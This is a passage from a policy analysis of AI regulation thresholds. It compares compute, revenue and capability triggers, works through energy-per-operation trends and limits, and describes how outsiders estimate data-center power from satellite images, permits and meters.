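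The sample statute would probably not have covered MiniMax or Z.ai, because each spent far less than $1 billion on research computing. Both were making competitive models, so this gap could matter soon. A lower limit would cover them, but also many harmless companies. Like operation thresholds, a spending trigger would also become outdated, because a dollar buys more computing each year.

Revenue is another possible trigger. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) favors it in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*. The firm argues that small and large companies alike need a lot of computing to build good models, so thresholds based on training don't distinguish between them. It invests in startups that a revenue threshold would exempt. Revenue is easy to audit, but it comes after a model's release, and a government laboratory may have none.

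Some who doubt operation thresholds still prefer them, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. A draft of an expert report on frontier AI policy for California, co-led by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani, took this view, and the Institute for Law & AI agreed in its 2025 comments. State law has since combined operation thresholds with developer-based ones. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that California's SB 53 applies its strictest rules only to frontier-model developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models and had a minimum computing cost of $100 million, but in March 2026 legislators replaced both provisions with California's wording.

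### Testing capabilities directly

The most direct rule would apply to any model that can do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the level at which such risks become intolerable. Better algorithms, distillation or more efficient chips wouldn't affect a rule based on capability, because it doesn't depend on how the developer made the model.

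Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, however, that if finding a dangerous capability brings legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for one, and that society currently depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks. Some dangers may also appear during training, before anyone can test the finished model. Compulsory tests could reduce the incentive not to look, but legislators would then have to decide which models to test.

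Tests are also hard to use between rival states. An inspector has to confirm that the model under test is the one the other side uses, without seeing its parameters. Scher and Thiergart think secure hardware could help, but in 2024 they described the science of testing as still at an early stage. Heim and Koessler expect regulators to need both capability thresholds and operation thresholds, so they consider it a mistake to ask which is better.

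### Giving each measure its own task

A combined scheme would use each measure for the task it suits best. A regulator would register facilities by their power and number of AI chips, classify models by training operations, and use test results to decide what a developer must do. An error in the estimated energy per operation would then matter less, because no legal duty would depend on converting a meter reading into operations.

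Chips may be a better basis for the register than megawatts. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onward, because few companies make them and distributed training makes any one building less important. Power would still be useful for finding sites and checking whether the declared number of chips is plausible.

This division of work is enough where companies mostly tell the truth. For agreements between rivals, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six separate ways of checking, called layers.

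| Layer | Evidence it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Logs of each chip's work | Inspectors may not trust the chip's supplier |
| Devices on the network | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| External sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared work adds up to the total computing | The analysis needs a separate, trusted set of computers |
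| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants | Other countries can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues designed each layer to check four things by its own means: whether the operator trained its models as declared, whether the models have the required properties, whether the operator has accounted for all computing at known sites, and whether there are unknown sites. If an operator tampered with the chips' logs, for example, the external sensors could still show more computing than the logs recorded.

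Combining layers is appealing because each can catch violations that the others miss. If each layer missed half of all violations, independently of the others, all six would miss only one violation in 64. Real layers are less independent, because the network devices and the sensors both depend on trusted computers to analyze their data. Anyone who compromised those computers could defeat both layers at once.

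The first three layers don't yet exist in a dependable form, and Baker and colleagues say that states could probably get around them unless much more research is done. Whistleblower programs and interviews need less preparation. The design also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. If algorithmic progress makes dangerous training possible below that size, having six layers won't help. Baker and colleagues also note that even perfect verification that a model took fewer than a given number of operations wouldn't show that the limit was set at the right level.

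### A developer in a combined scheme

A scheme could register sites of 5 megawatts or more and require tests for models above 10²⁶ operations. A developer's 20-megawatt site with 8,000 Rubin GPUs, at 2.5 kilowatts each including overhead, would go on the register because of its power, and inspectors would count the chips.

The developer declares the following uses of the whole cluster over 90 days. The operation counts are based on FP8, with 40% utilization in pre-training and 15% in reinforcement learning.

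| Use | Days | Operations toward the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 18 | 8.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Exploratory experiments | 30 | Not counted |
| Serving users | 29.3 | Not counted |
| Unexplained | 2.7 | Unknown |

The model's total is about 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the threshold. It exceeds the threshold only because reinforcement learning is counted along with pre-training. The developer has to notify the regulator and test the model. If the tests find nothing alarming, the developer has no further duties beyond the paperwork. If the model gives substantial help with biological weapons, the developer has to add safeguards and test it again before release.

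With $300 million in revenue and $400 million in research spending, the company would be exempt from both California's strictest duties and Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule. Of these triggers, only the operation count would bring its model to the regulator's attention.

The unexplained 2.7 days are only 3% of the cluster's time, but at the pre-training rate, the chips could perform 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in that period, enough to train another model past the EU's threshold. A domestic regulator might accept an explanation such as maintenance, but treaty inspectors would want further evidence, perhaps from power sensors or interviews with the engineers.

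Suppose the developer then distills the model into a smaller one, using 3% as many operations as the original took, the same ratio as for DistilBERT. The student takes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and needs no test, although it may be nearly as capable as its teacher. The scheme would need another provision to cover the student, such as treating a teacher and its students as one family.

### The defense of a cheap first filter

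Defenders of operation thresholds can reasonably answer much of this criticism by saying that a first filter can be crude if tests decide what follows. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) acknowledges that the thresholds are imprecise and defends them as a simple way to select models for closer attention. The Transformer essay adds that the most advanced language models have consistently been those with the most training, so a threshold near the top should give early warning of new capabilities.

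The defense works less well for models below the threshold. Testing can show that a model the filter selected is harmless, but a dangerous model the filter misses doesn't get tested. As algorithms improve and distillation spreads, more of the dangerous models are likely to fall below the threshold.

Adjusting the threshold doesn't resolve this. To keep the cost of filtering down, regulators have to raise the threshold as more companies reach it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. But to keep catching a capability that takes fewer operations each year, regulators have to lower the threshold. The Transformer essay acknowledges this question but doesn't address it, because the essay is about detecting dangerous capabilities when they first appear, not controlling them once they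 are common.

The clause on similar capabilities in some versions of California's SB 1047 would have covered this gap. The essay calls the clause "a bit of a fudge" but defends it as necessary in a fast-moving industry. But a regulator can establish similar capabilities only by testing the smaller models too, and the filter was supposed to save that expense.

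## How much computation a unit of energy buys

A regulator can convert an operation threshold into an amount of electricity for any one chip with a short calculation. But the amount varies a good deal between chips and keeps falling as chips improve. A limit set in watts or joules would therefore allow more computing every year unless regulators kept lowering it.

### Converting 10²⁶ operations into electricity

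Take California's threshold and a developer who trains on H100s in FP16. By NVIDIA's specifications, the chip peaks at 989 trillion operations per second in that format. At 40% utilization it performs about 396 trillion, so the run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 70 million chip-hours

Its share of the server, the network and the cooling roughly doubles the chip's own 700 watts, to 1.4 kilowatts at the site boundary:

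70 million hours × 1.4 kW ≈ 98 million kWh = 98 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

A 50-megawatt site would use that much in 82 days at full power.

Two of these inputs, utilization and overhead, are uncertain. If the chips drew the same power in each case, the total would be 131 GWh at 30% utilization and 79 GWh at 50%. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the GPUs' share of a data center's power at about 40% instead of the half assumed here, which would raise the total to 123 GWh. The choice of chip and numeric format makes a bigger difference than either input. The table repeats the calculation for other chips at 40% utilization.

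| Chip | Power per chip with overhead (kW) | FP16 (GWh) | FP8 (GWh) | Four-bit (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 (2020) | 0.8 | 178 | Not available | Not available |
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 1.4 | 98 | 49 | Not available |
| Google Ironwood (2025) | 1.1 | Not stated | 16 | Not available |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 2.5 | 43 | 9.9 | 5.0 |

The A100 figure comes from NVIDIA's data sheet, which gives 312 trillion FP16 operations per second and a TDP of 400 watts. The wattage is doubled to cover the rest of the installation, as for the H100. NVIDIA's figure for Rubin, 40,000 GPUs in 100 megawatts, already includes the rest of the installation. Google's *Ironwood* (2025) describes a group of 9,216 chips that performs 42.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and draws nearly 10 megawatts. Such a group would need 68 days and about 16 GWh to reach 10²⁶ operations. Google doesn't specify whether the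 10 megawatts cover cooling, and if they don't, the total is probably closer to 20 GWh than 16.

Every entry in the table is the energy needed for 10²⁶ operations, and the highest is 36 times the lowest. From the H100 to Rubin, that energy fell by a factor of 2.3 in FP16 and by a factor of 5 in FP8. Recent gains have therefore come largely in the narrower formats, so a developer who needs 16-bit arithmetic benefits much less from a new chip than one who can train with eight or four bits.

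The energy efficiency of Google's newest training chip, the TPU 8t, is harder to determine. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt but gives neither a wattage nor the number format used in the comparison. The format matters because four-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of the chip's main matrix unit. A run of 10²⁶ FP8 operations would take about 8 GWh if the twofold gain holds in FP8, but still about 16 GWh if the comparison is between four-bit arithmetic on the new chip and FP8 on Ironwood. A regulator would need both details before setting a conversion rate for this chip.

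### Computing per megawatt at real sites

Epoch AI's estimates allow a similar comparison between working data centers. The table includes the three sites discussed earlier and adds Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, Google's in Omaha, Nebraska, and Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. The last column divides each site's computing speed by its IT power. Epoch AI has published more than one estimate for Colossus 2, but they give the same ratio.

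| Site | Main chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | NVIDIA | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | NVIDIA | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Colossus 2 | NVIDIA | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Google Omaha | Google TPU | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

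A megawatt at Abilene supports about 2.6 times as much computing as a megawatt at Horinger. The real gap is probably wider, because NVIDIA's more mature software, according to Epoch AI, lets its customers use more of their chips' peak speed. The gap is also likely to grow as American companies install Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt installation would provide about 3,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt, more than seven times Horinger's figure.

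These ratios are partly assumptions. For most sites Epoch AI doesn't know how many chips there are. It estimates the IT power, infers the type of chip from the owner and the date, and divides the power by what each such chip needs. The site's power then cancels out of the ratio, leaving

H100-equivalents per kilowatt = speed of one chip in H100s ÷ (its power in kW × 1.74)

where 1.74 is the allowance for the other computing equipment. For the H100 itself this gives 1 ÷ (0.7 × 1.74), or about 820 per megawatt, at any site of any size. New Carlisle's 790 is therefore mostly a statement about Amazon's chips, and it would change if Epoch AI had guessed the wrong generation. Abilene's ratio is better founded, because the company that built the site has published figures for both its power and its number of GPUs.

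The same caution applies to forecasts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes five buildings with 79 megawatts of IT power each, three of them operating. The first opened in 2024 with the equivalent of 40,000 H100s, and the third opened in June 2026 with 111,000. Epoch AI expects the fifth to open in July 2028 with 401,000, ten times as much computing as the first for the same IT power. Computing across the whole site would grow 4.5-fold by late 2028, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents, while IT power would grow only 1.7-fold. Google had not started the last two buildings when a satellite photographed the site in May, so both the buildings and the chips in them are guesses.

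At Horinger, computation per megawatt may fall instead. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents on 351 megawatts in early 2028, or about 400 per megawatt, down from 480. The last building would use Huawei's new Ascend 950DT, which has about half the H100's speed in FP8. Huawei chose smaller pieces of silicon for this generation, probably to get more working chips from each wafer. Empty racks may also explain part of the low figure, since Epoch AI assumes that Huawei fills only about 76% of them. Efficiency doesn't improve at a single worldwide rate that a treaty could specify.

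### The trend in operations per joule

The most recent estimate of how quickly NVIDIA's chips are becoming more energy-efficient comes from *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of whether it is cheaper to keep AI-generated content or to generate it again. It divides each chip's rated power by its peak speed to get energy per operation. A trillion FP16 operations took 14.14 joules on the P100 of 2016, 1.28 on the A100 of 2020 and 0.44 on the B200 of 2024. In the fitted trend, energy per operation falls by 31% a year, so operations per joule rise by 45%. If each chip uses its narrowest number format, energy per operation falls by 42% a year and operations per joule rise by 72%.

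Other measurements give similar or slower rates when the number format is held constant. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covers GPUs and TPUs in FP16. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) follows the ranking of the most efficient supercomputers, in which the top efficiency rose from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023. That ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic, so it excludes any gain from narrower formats.

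*CEO-DC* (2025) estimates energy efficiency from training jobs instead of data sheets. It uses each year's most energy-efficient results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which companies train the same models to the same quality. The efficiency of these results doubled every 23 months on average.

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Most efficient supercomputers | 31% | 3.8 times |
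| Leading AI chips, FP16 | 40% | 5.4 times |
| MLPerf training jobs | 44% | 6.1 times |
| NVIDIA data-center chips, FP16 | 45% | 6.4 times |
| NVIDIA data-center chips, narrowest format | 72% | 15 times |

Efficiency gains in MLPerf vary widely around the average, depending on the task. Efficiency doubled every 10 months for fine-tuning a Llama 2 language model and every 69 months for training ResNet, an older image-recognition network. Over five years, those rates would compound to gains of 64-fold and 1.8-fold, though the Llama rate comes from only four results in three rounds of the benchmark, which is too little data for a five-year projection. It still suggests that efficiency improves fastest on the tasks the industry currently cares about, which are the tasks a frontier AI rule would cover.

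The last row is the relevant one for a regulator who counts every operation equally, as the European Commission does, because developers can move to narrower formats without changing their operation count. That row also fits the newest hardware. Going from FP8 on the H100 to four-bit arithmetic on Rubin cuts the energy for 10²⁶ operations tenfold in four years, an efficiency gain slightly faster than 72% a year. Google reports that Ironwood is nearly 30 times as power-efficient as its 2018 TPU, a gain of 63% a year. Google's comparison is based on FP8, which some of the earlier chips could only emulate.

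This pace is about as fast as Dennard scaling, which allowed 2.8 times as much computing at constant power every two years. It probably can't last as long. Chip designers have already gone from 16 bits to four, and they can halve that only twice more before reaching a single bit. The FP16 trend has slowed too. Energy per operation fell 11-fold between the P100 and the A100, helped by new circuits for multiplying matrices, but only 2.9-fold between the A100 and the B200. The later drop amounts to an efficiency gain of 31% a year, the same as for supercomputers.

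### The physical ceiling

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far such improvements could go. CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips. They consider a chip that handles four-bit numbers and add up two costs for each operation:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The first term is the energy used to switch transistors, where Q is the heat from one switch and N is the number of transistors that switch. The second term is the energy used to charge the wires between them, assuming one wire for each transistor that switches. C is the capacitance per meter of wire, L is the average length of a wire and V is the voltage.

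Landauer's principle sets a lower limit on Q, because erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. A transistor that has to work reliably needs perhaps 10 to 100 times that minimum. To estimate N, Ho and colleagues start with a multiplier circuit of about 300 transistors, of which a tenth switch at any one time. That gives 30, and they allow up to 3,000 to cover control circuits. Such overhead is large in real chips. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every FP16 operation it performs in a clock cycle, although many of them serve other formats or purposes. Ho and colleagues allow a voltage of 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. They leave out leakage because the transistor designs of the 2010s leak so much less than earlier ones that it would hardly affect the result.

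None of these values is known exactly, so Ho and colleagues drew random combinations from the ranges and calculated the maximum efficiency for each. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction. They divided this by 16 to compare it with the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² FP16 operations per joule, because the energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. The resulting limit is 207 times the H100's efficiency, and they interpret this as a 50% chance that progress will stop by that point. One standard deviation either way gives limits of about 40 and 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

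A 207-fold improvement would take about 14 years from the H100's release in 2022 if efficiency grew 45% a year. It would take about 21 years if efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, the slower rate that Ho and colleagues cite for GPUs in FP32. A fixed energy threshold would therefore probably keep allowing more computation until the late 2030s or early 2040s, and regulators can't plan on efficiency leveling off soon.

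The total drift could be much larger than 207-fold, because that figure compares operations of the same precision, whereas an operation threshold counts a four-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Without the division by 16, the ceiling is about 3,300 times the H100's efficiency in FP16. With the same utilization and overhead as before, 10²⁶ operations would then take about 30 megawatt-hours instead of 98 gigawatt-hours. A one-megawatt site would use that much in 30 hours. Rubin has already achieved part of this gain, since it performs about 1.4 × 10¹³ four-bit operations per joule of a whole site's electricity. The ceiling is still about 340 times higher, partly because Rubin's figure includes electricity for cooling and other equipment outside the chip.

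The estimate could be too high or too low. Ho and colleagues count only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, but fetching data from separate memory chips uses far more energy, so real systems may fall well short of the estimated limit. They also exclude several technologies that could exceed it, including analog chips, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy used in each switching operation instead of turning it into heat. They think reversible circuits would require a major redesign of today's chips.

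### Hardware progress and algorithmic progress

Hardware is only one reason a fixed line loosens. Algorithmic progress also lets developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, and that affects both kinds of threshold. Suppose operations per joule grow by a factor h each year, and the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor a. After t years, a developer under a fixed operation threshold can achieve what would originally have taken

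aᵗ times as many operations

and a developer under a fixed energy threshold can achieve what would have taken

(a × h)ᵗ times as many

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that put a, the yearly growth factor for algorithmic efficiency, at roughly 3 to 4. If a is 3 and h, the yearly growth factor for hardware energy efficiency, is 1.45, then after five years a fixed operation threshold allows about 240 times as much effective computation, and a fixed energy threshold allows about 1,550 times as much. If h is 1.72, the factor for the energy threshold rises to about 3,700.

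Most of this drift comes from better algorithms, which also make frequent revision of an operation threshold necessary. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for a quarter to a third of the drift in these examples, and for less if algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Ho's later best guess. But an energy threshold depends on the uncertain rate of hardware improvement as well as that of algorithms, and hardware adds a factor of 6 to 15 over five years, which is large enough to determine which developers the rule covers.

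As chips become more efficient, a fixed power threshold permits more computation, which might even help a regulator who only wants to pick out the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training computation for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, while the power needed to train a frontier model has only roughly doubled each year, according to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. More efficient chips and longer runs can account for much of the difference. If both trends continued for five years, the largest runs would grow 3,125-fold relative to a fixed operation threshold but only about 32-fold relative to a fixed power threshold. The power threshold would stay closer to the frontier, so fewer companies would cross it, easing the strain on regulators that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* predicts under a static operation threshold.

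The smaller caseload leaves out models that may still need inspection. A model that was worth inspecting when the regulator set the threshold is just as dangerous if a developer trains it five years later with less electricity. A fixed power threshold makes sense for tracking the leading developers, but it works badly for a rule meant to catch every model above a certain level of danger.

### Lowering the line on a schedule

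An obvious remedy is to lower the energy threshold each year by as much as energy per operation falls. If that fall is d, then

threshold after t years = starting threshold × (1 − d)ᵗ

Starting from 98 GWh, the two rates in *To Store or To Regenerate?* give the following schedules for holding the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

| Years after the start | Falling 31% a year (GWh) | Falling 42% a year (GWh) |
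|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 98 |
| 1 | 68 | 57 |
| 2 | 47 | 33 |
| 3 | 32 | 19 |
| 5 | 15 | 6 |

If legislators assumed that energy per operation would fall by 31% a year and it fell by 42%, the rule would allow 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations after five years. If they assumed 42% and it fell by 31%, the rule would apply to runs of about 4 × 10²⁵. After one year the two schedules differ by only 19%, which is within the 30% error that the EU accepts in developers' own counts. A yearly revision based on current chips could therefore work tolerably well, but a schedule fixed five years ahead could miss by more than a factor of two even if both trends held.

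Efficiency also doesn't improve smoothly. NVIDIA claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of its predecessor, Blackwell. A threshold falling 31% a year would take four and a half years to fall by the same factor. NVIDIA also advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt for inference. An official revising the threshold would have to choose between these claims, or ignore both and measure typical training runs.

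Old chips are a more serious difficulty. Ho and colleagues put a GPU's useful life at about five years, so several generations are always in use together. Once the threshold had fallen to 15 GWh, a developer training in FP8 on Rubin GPUs would cross it at about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, one using H100s in FP16 at 1.6 × 10²⁵, and one using A100s at less than 9 × 10²⁴. The rule would be strictest for developers with the oldest equipment, who are more likely to be universities or small companies than frontier developers. A schedule based on NVIDIA's chips would also steadily tighten the limit on Chinese developers who depend on Huawei's, while one based on Huawei's chips would hardly restrain American developers.

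If the regulator instead set a separate energy threshold for each chip and format, an inspector would have to establish which chips a developer used, in what format and at what utilization. That information and the hours of use are enough to calculate the number of operations directly by the hardware method, so the energy threshold would amount to an operation threshold with an extra conversion.

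The effect of a falling limit on sites depends on whether it caps power or only triggers reporting. A 50-megawatt cap that fell 31% a year would be 34.5 megawatts after one year and about 8 after five. The owner of a site that was legal when built would have to keep buying new chips or switch off part of it. A falling reporting threshold would be much less harsh, since it would only add sites to the register, but it would eventually reach loads too small to stand out. At the same rate, the EU's 500-kilowatt threshold for energy reporting would fall to about 78 kilowatts in five years.

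Existing law offers little guidance on how to run such a schedule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the AI Act contains no formula for adjusting its operation threshold. The paper cites a recommendation by Erben and co-authors to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that having the power to change a threshold doesn't settle how experts should choose the new one, and they suggest calibrating it against capability tests. An energy threshold could be calibrated the same way. Officials would test the most capable models trained with slightly less than the permitted energy, and lower the threshold if the results were worrying. They wouldn't need separate estimates of hardware and algorithmic progress, because the tests would reflect both.

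Such a review would be needed at least once a year to keep up with the trends above. The Commission has been slow to update its operation threshold, which is a reason to doubt that reviews would happen that often.

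## What an outsider can measure at a data center

Officials need current information about chips and sites to keep a threshold up to date, and operators supply most of this information. Outsiders can check some of it with satellite images, permits, utility records, electricity meters and the sensors built into chips. Measurements taken closer to the chip are usually more accurate but require more cooperation from the operator.

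### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. Anyone can buy a satellite image of this equipment without the operator's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the cost of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have ten-meter pixels, which show when builders clear the land but are far too coarse for counting fans. Epoch AI prefers pixels of 30 centimeters or less for counting fans.

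Epoch AI usually learns of a site from company announcements, news reports or its own earlier research. It then looks for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which in combination distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory. Once it has found the building, it estimates the power in five steps:

1. Analysts identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and the fans on each, and measure the fans.
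2. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these features into the heat that one unit can remove.
3. Analysts multiply by the number of units and divide by an overhead factor, because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. The result is the IT power.
4. They multiply IT power by a peak PUE to get the power of the whole facility. The default is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.
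5. They infer the type of chip from the owner and the opening date, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale. Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the other computing equipment, gives the number of chips.

Suppose the cooling units at a site can remove 110 megawatts of heat and the overhead factor is 1.1. The IT power is then 100 megawatts, and a large cloud company's facility would need 120 megawatts. If the chips are 1,200-watt Blackwells, each needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power, so the site can support about 48,000 of them.

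This method estimates how much power a site could draw, so a half-empty building with all its cooling installed would get the same figure as a full one. Analysts can't measure fan speeds from an image, but they can sometimes tell whether the fans are turning. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* infers that a building was operating from the colored streaks that moving fans left in the image. Thermal images could provide better evidence of activity. The Federation of American Scientists mentions HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that records heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters.

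### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI has two cases in which it could compare its cooling estimate with the true cooling capacity, and it reports near-perfect agreement in both. One is a building at Google's Omaha site with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which by standard industry conversions corresponds to

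144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The close match confirms only the cooling capacity. Epoch AI currently estimates the IT power of the entire Omaha site at 237 megawatts, or 79 megawatts for each of its three operating buildings. The towers may therefore serve more than one building, or Google may have installed much more cooling than the computers need. Either way, an analyst who took the 210.5 megawatts as the building's IT power would have overestimated it by a factor of more than two.

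In other cases Epoch AI had a reference value from another source, such as an IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The model's predictions were 77% to 118% of those values. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so errors at new sites are probably larger. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. A more realistic guide is Epoch AI's estimate that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 100 megawatts, that means a range of 71 to 140 megawatts.

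The largest known error came from misidentifying cooling equipment. Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin using its model for evaporative cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The units were actually air-cooled condensers, which remove less heat for their size. Analysts caught the mistake because the estimate was unrealistic for a building of that size, and they might not notice a smaller error.

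Other evidence can narrow the range. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources, including direct reports of the site's power and estimates based on its chips and cooling. The resulting figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

The method does not work at all on some buildings. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

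Epoch AI estimated that on December 3, 2026, its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It listed 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. When the project began a year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 American sites and about 15% of world capacity. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so the missing 54% isn't necessarily hard to find. A small organization with no inspection powers has located roughly half of the world's AI computing, while no comparable public record exists of the operations used to train models.

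Images also help check company announcements. In April 2025 the developer Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete at its planned 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that builders had not yet finished the foundations, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The steelwork did not appear to be nearing completion until August.

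### Permits and utility records

Data centers in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators. The permit lists the number and size of the generators the owner plans. Operators often install enough backup to run the whole site at its peak, so adding up the generators' capacities gives an estimate of the site's power. Epoch AI warns that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup than that, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high if the owner later scales back the project. An outsider can read a permit without the operator's help, but only if the local government publishes it, and many don't.

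Permits are also reliable only if the operator complies with them. At the first Colossus data center in Memphis, officials offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. By April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35, so an official relying on the permits would have missed more than half of them. After local complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image in October showed 12. The problem recurred, and The Decoder reports that the civil rights organization NAACP sued xAI over nearly 30 unpermitted turbines at its data center near Memphis.

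Utility records describe the grid connection more precisely. Memphis's public utility announced in May 2025 that the first Colossus site was receiving 150 megawatts, 142 of them through a new substation, and that xAI had asked for another 150. The Federation of American Scientists compares the 300-megawatt total with estimates of about 200 to 500 megawatts from Epoch AI's cooling method. Its analyst could also guess the capacity of a substation under construction because it looked about the same size in the images as the one the utility had described.

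A request for a grid connection shows how much power the operator wants, perhaps long before the operator can use it. Fortune (2025) reported in January that the utility was still reviewing the request for the additional 150 megawatts, while xAI was already discussing an expansion that might more than triple the site's power needs. Billing records are better evidence of actual use, but obtaining them requires the cooperation of the utility and, in a foreign country, probably of its government. Like any record of grid supply, they omit electricity that the operator generates itself.

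### The disputed gigawatt at Colossus 2

On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operating as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch AI disagreed two days later. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, 3DTested's copy of a Tom's Hardware article, reports that Epoch AI had found only about 350 megawatts of cooling. At up to 1,200 watts each, the advertised 550,000 Blackwell GPUs alone could produce 660 megawatts of heat, so the cooling was too little to run them all at full power, even in winter.

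The company's later stock-market filing supports Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the filing shows that the site's first cluster had about 110,000 GPUs, a fifth of the advertised number, and used 210 megawatts for its servers. A similar cluster followed in April. By mid-June, Epoch AI estimated the site's IT power at 946 megawatts, which implies more than 1.1 gigawatts for the whole facility.

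| Date in 2026 | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| January 13 | 239 | 278,000 |
| April 6 | 490 | 556,000 |
| June 15 | 946 | 1,112,000 |

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the facility would reach a gigawatt in February. In January it changed the forecast to May, which was about right.

The case supports satellite measurement less strongly than it first appears to, because the IT power figures in the table match the company's own figures for server power (210, 430 and 830 megawatts) multiplied by 1.14, Epoch AI's allowance for other computing equipment. The images mainly helped establish when each cluster came into use and whether the company's figures were plausible. For June, Epoch AI's analysts estimated about 850 megawatts of IT power from the cooling equipment and about 900 from the gas turbines, both within about 10% of the table's 946. They were comparing these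 estimates with the filing, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be in a blind test.

Still, outsiders could tell within two days that a public claim was probably too high by a factor of about three. An error of a factor of 1.4 is small enough for that purpose but would be too large for checking whether a site complied with a limit of, say, 900 megawatts.

### Meters at the site

With access to the building, a verifier can measure the electricity directly. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes a test in which researchers connected a laboratory meter to the four power supplies of a server with four H100s. Its error was at most 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the measuring range. At the settings they used, the range was 16 amperes at 250 volts, or 4,000 watts per channel. If each power supply drew one kilowatt, the possible error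 would be

0.0007 × 1,000 + 0.0004 × 4,000 = 2.3 watts

or 0.23%. Even a much cruder meter would be far more accurate than a satellite estimate.

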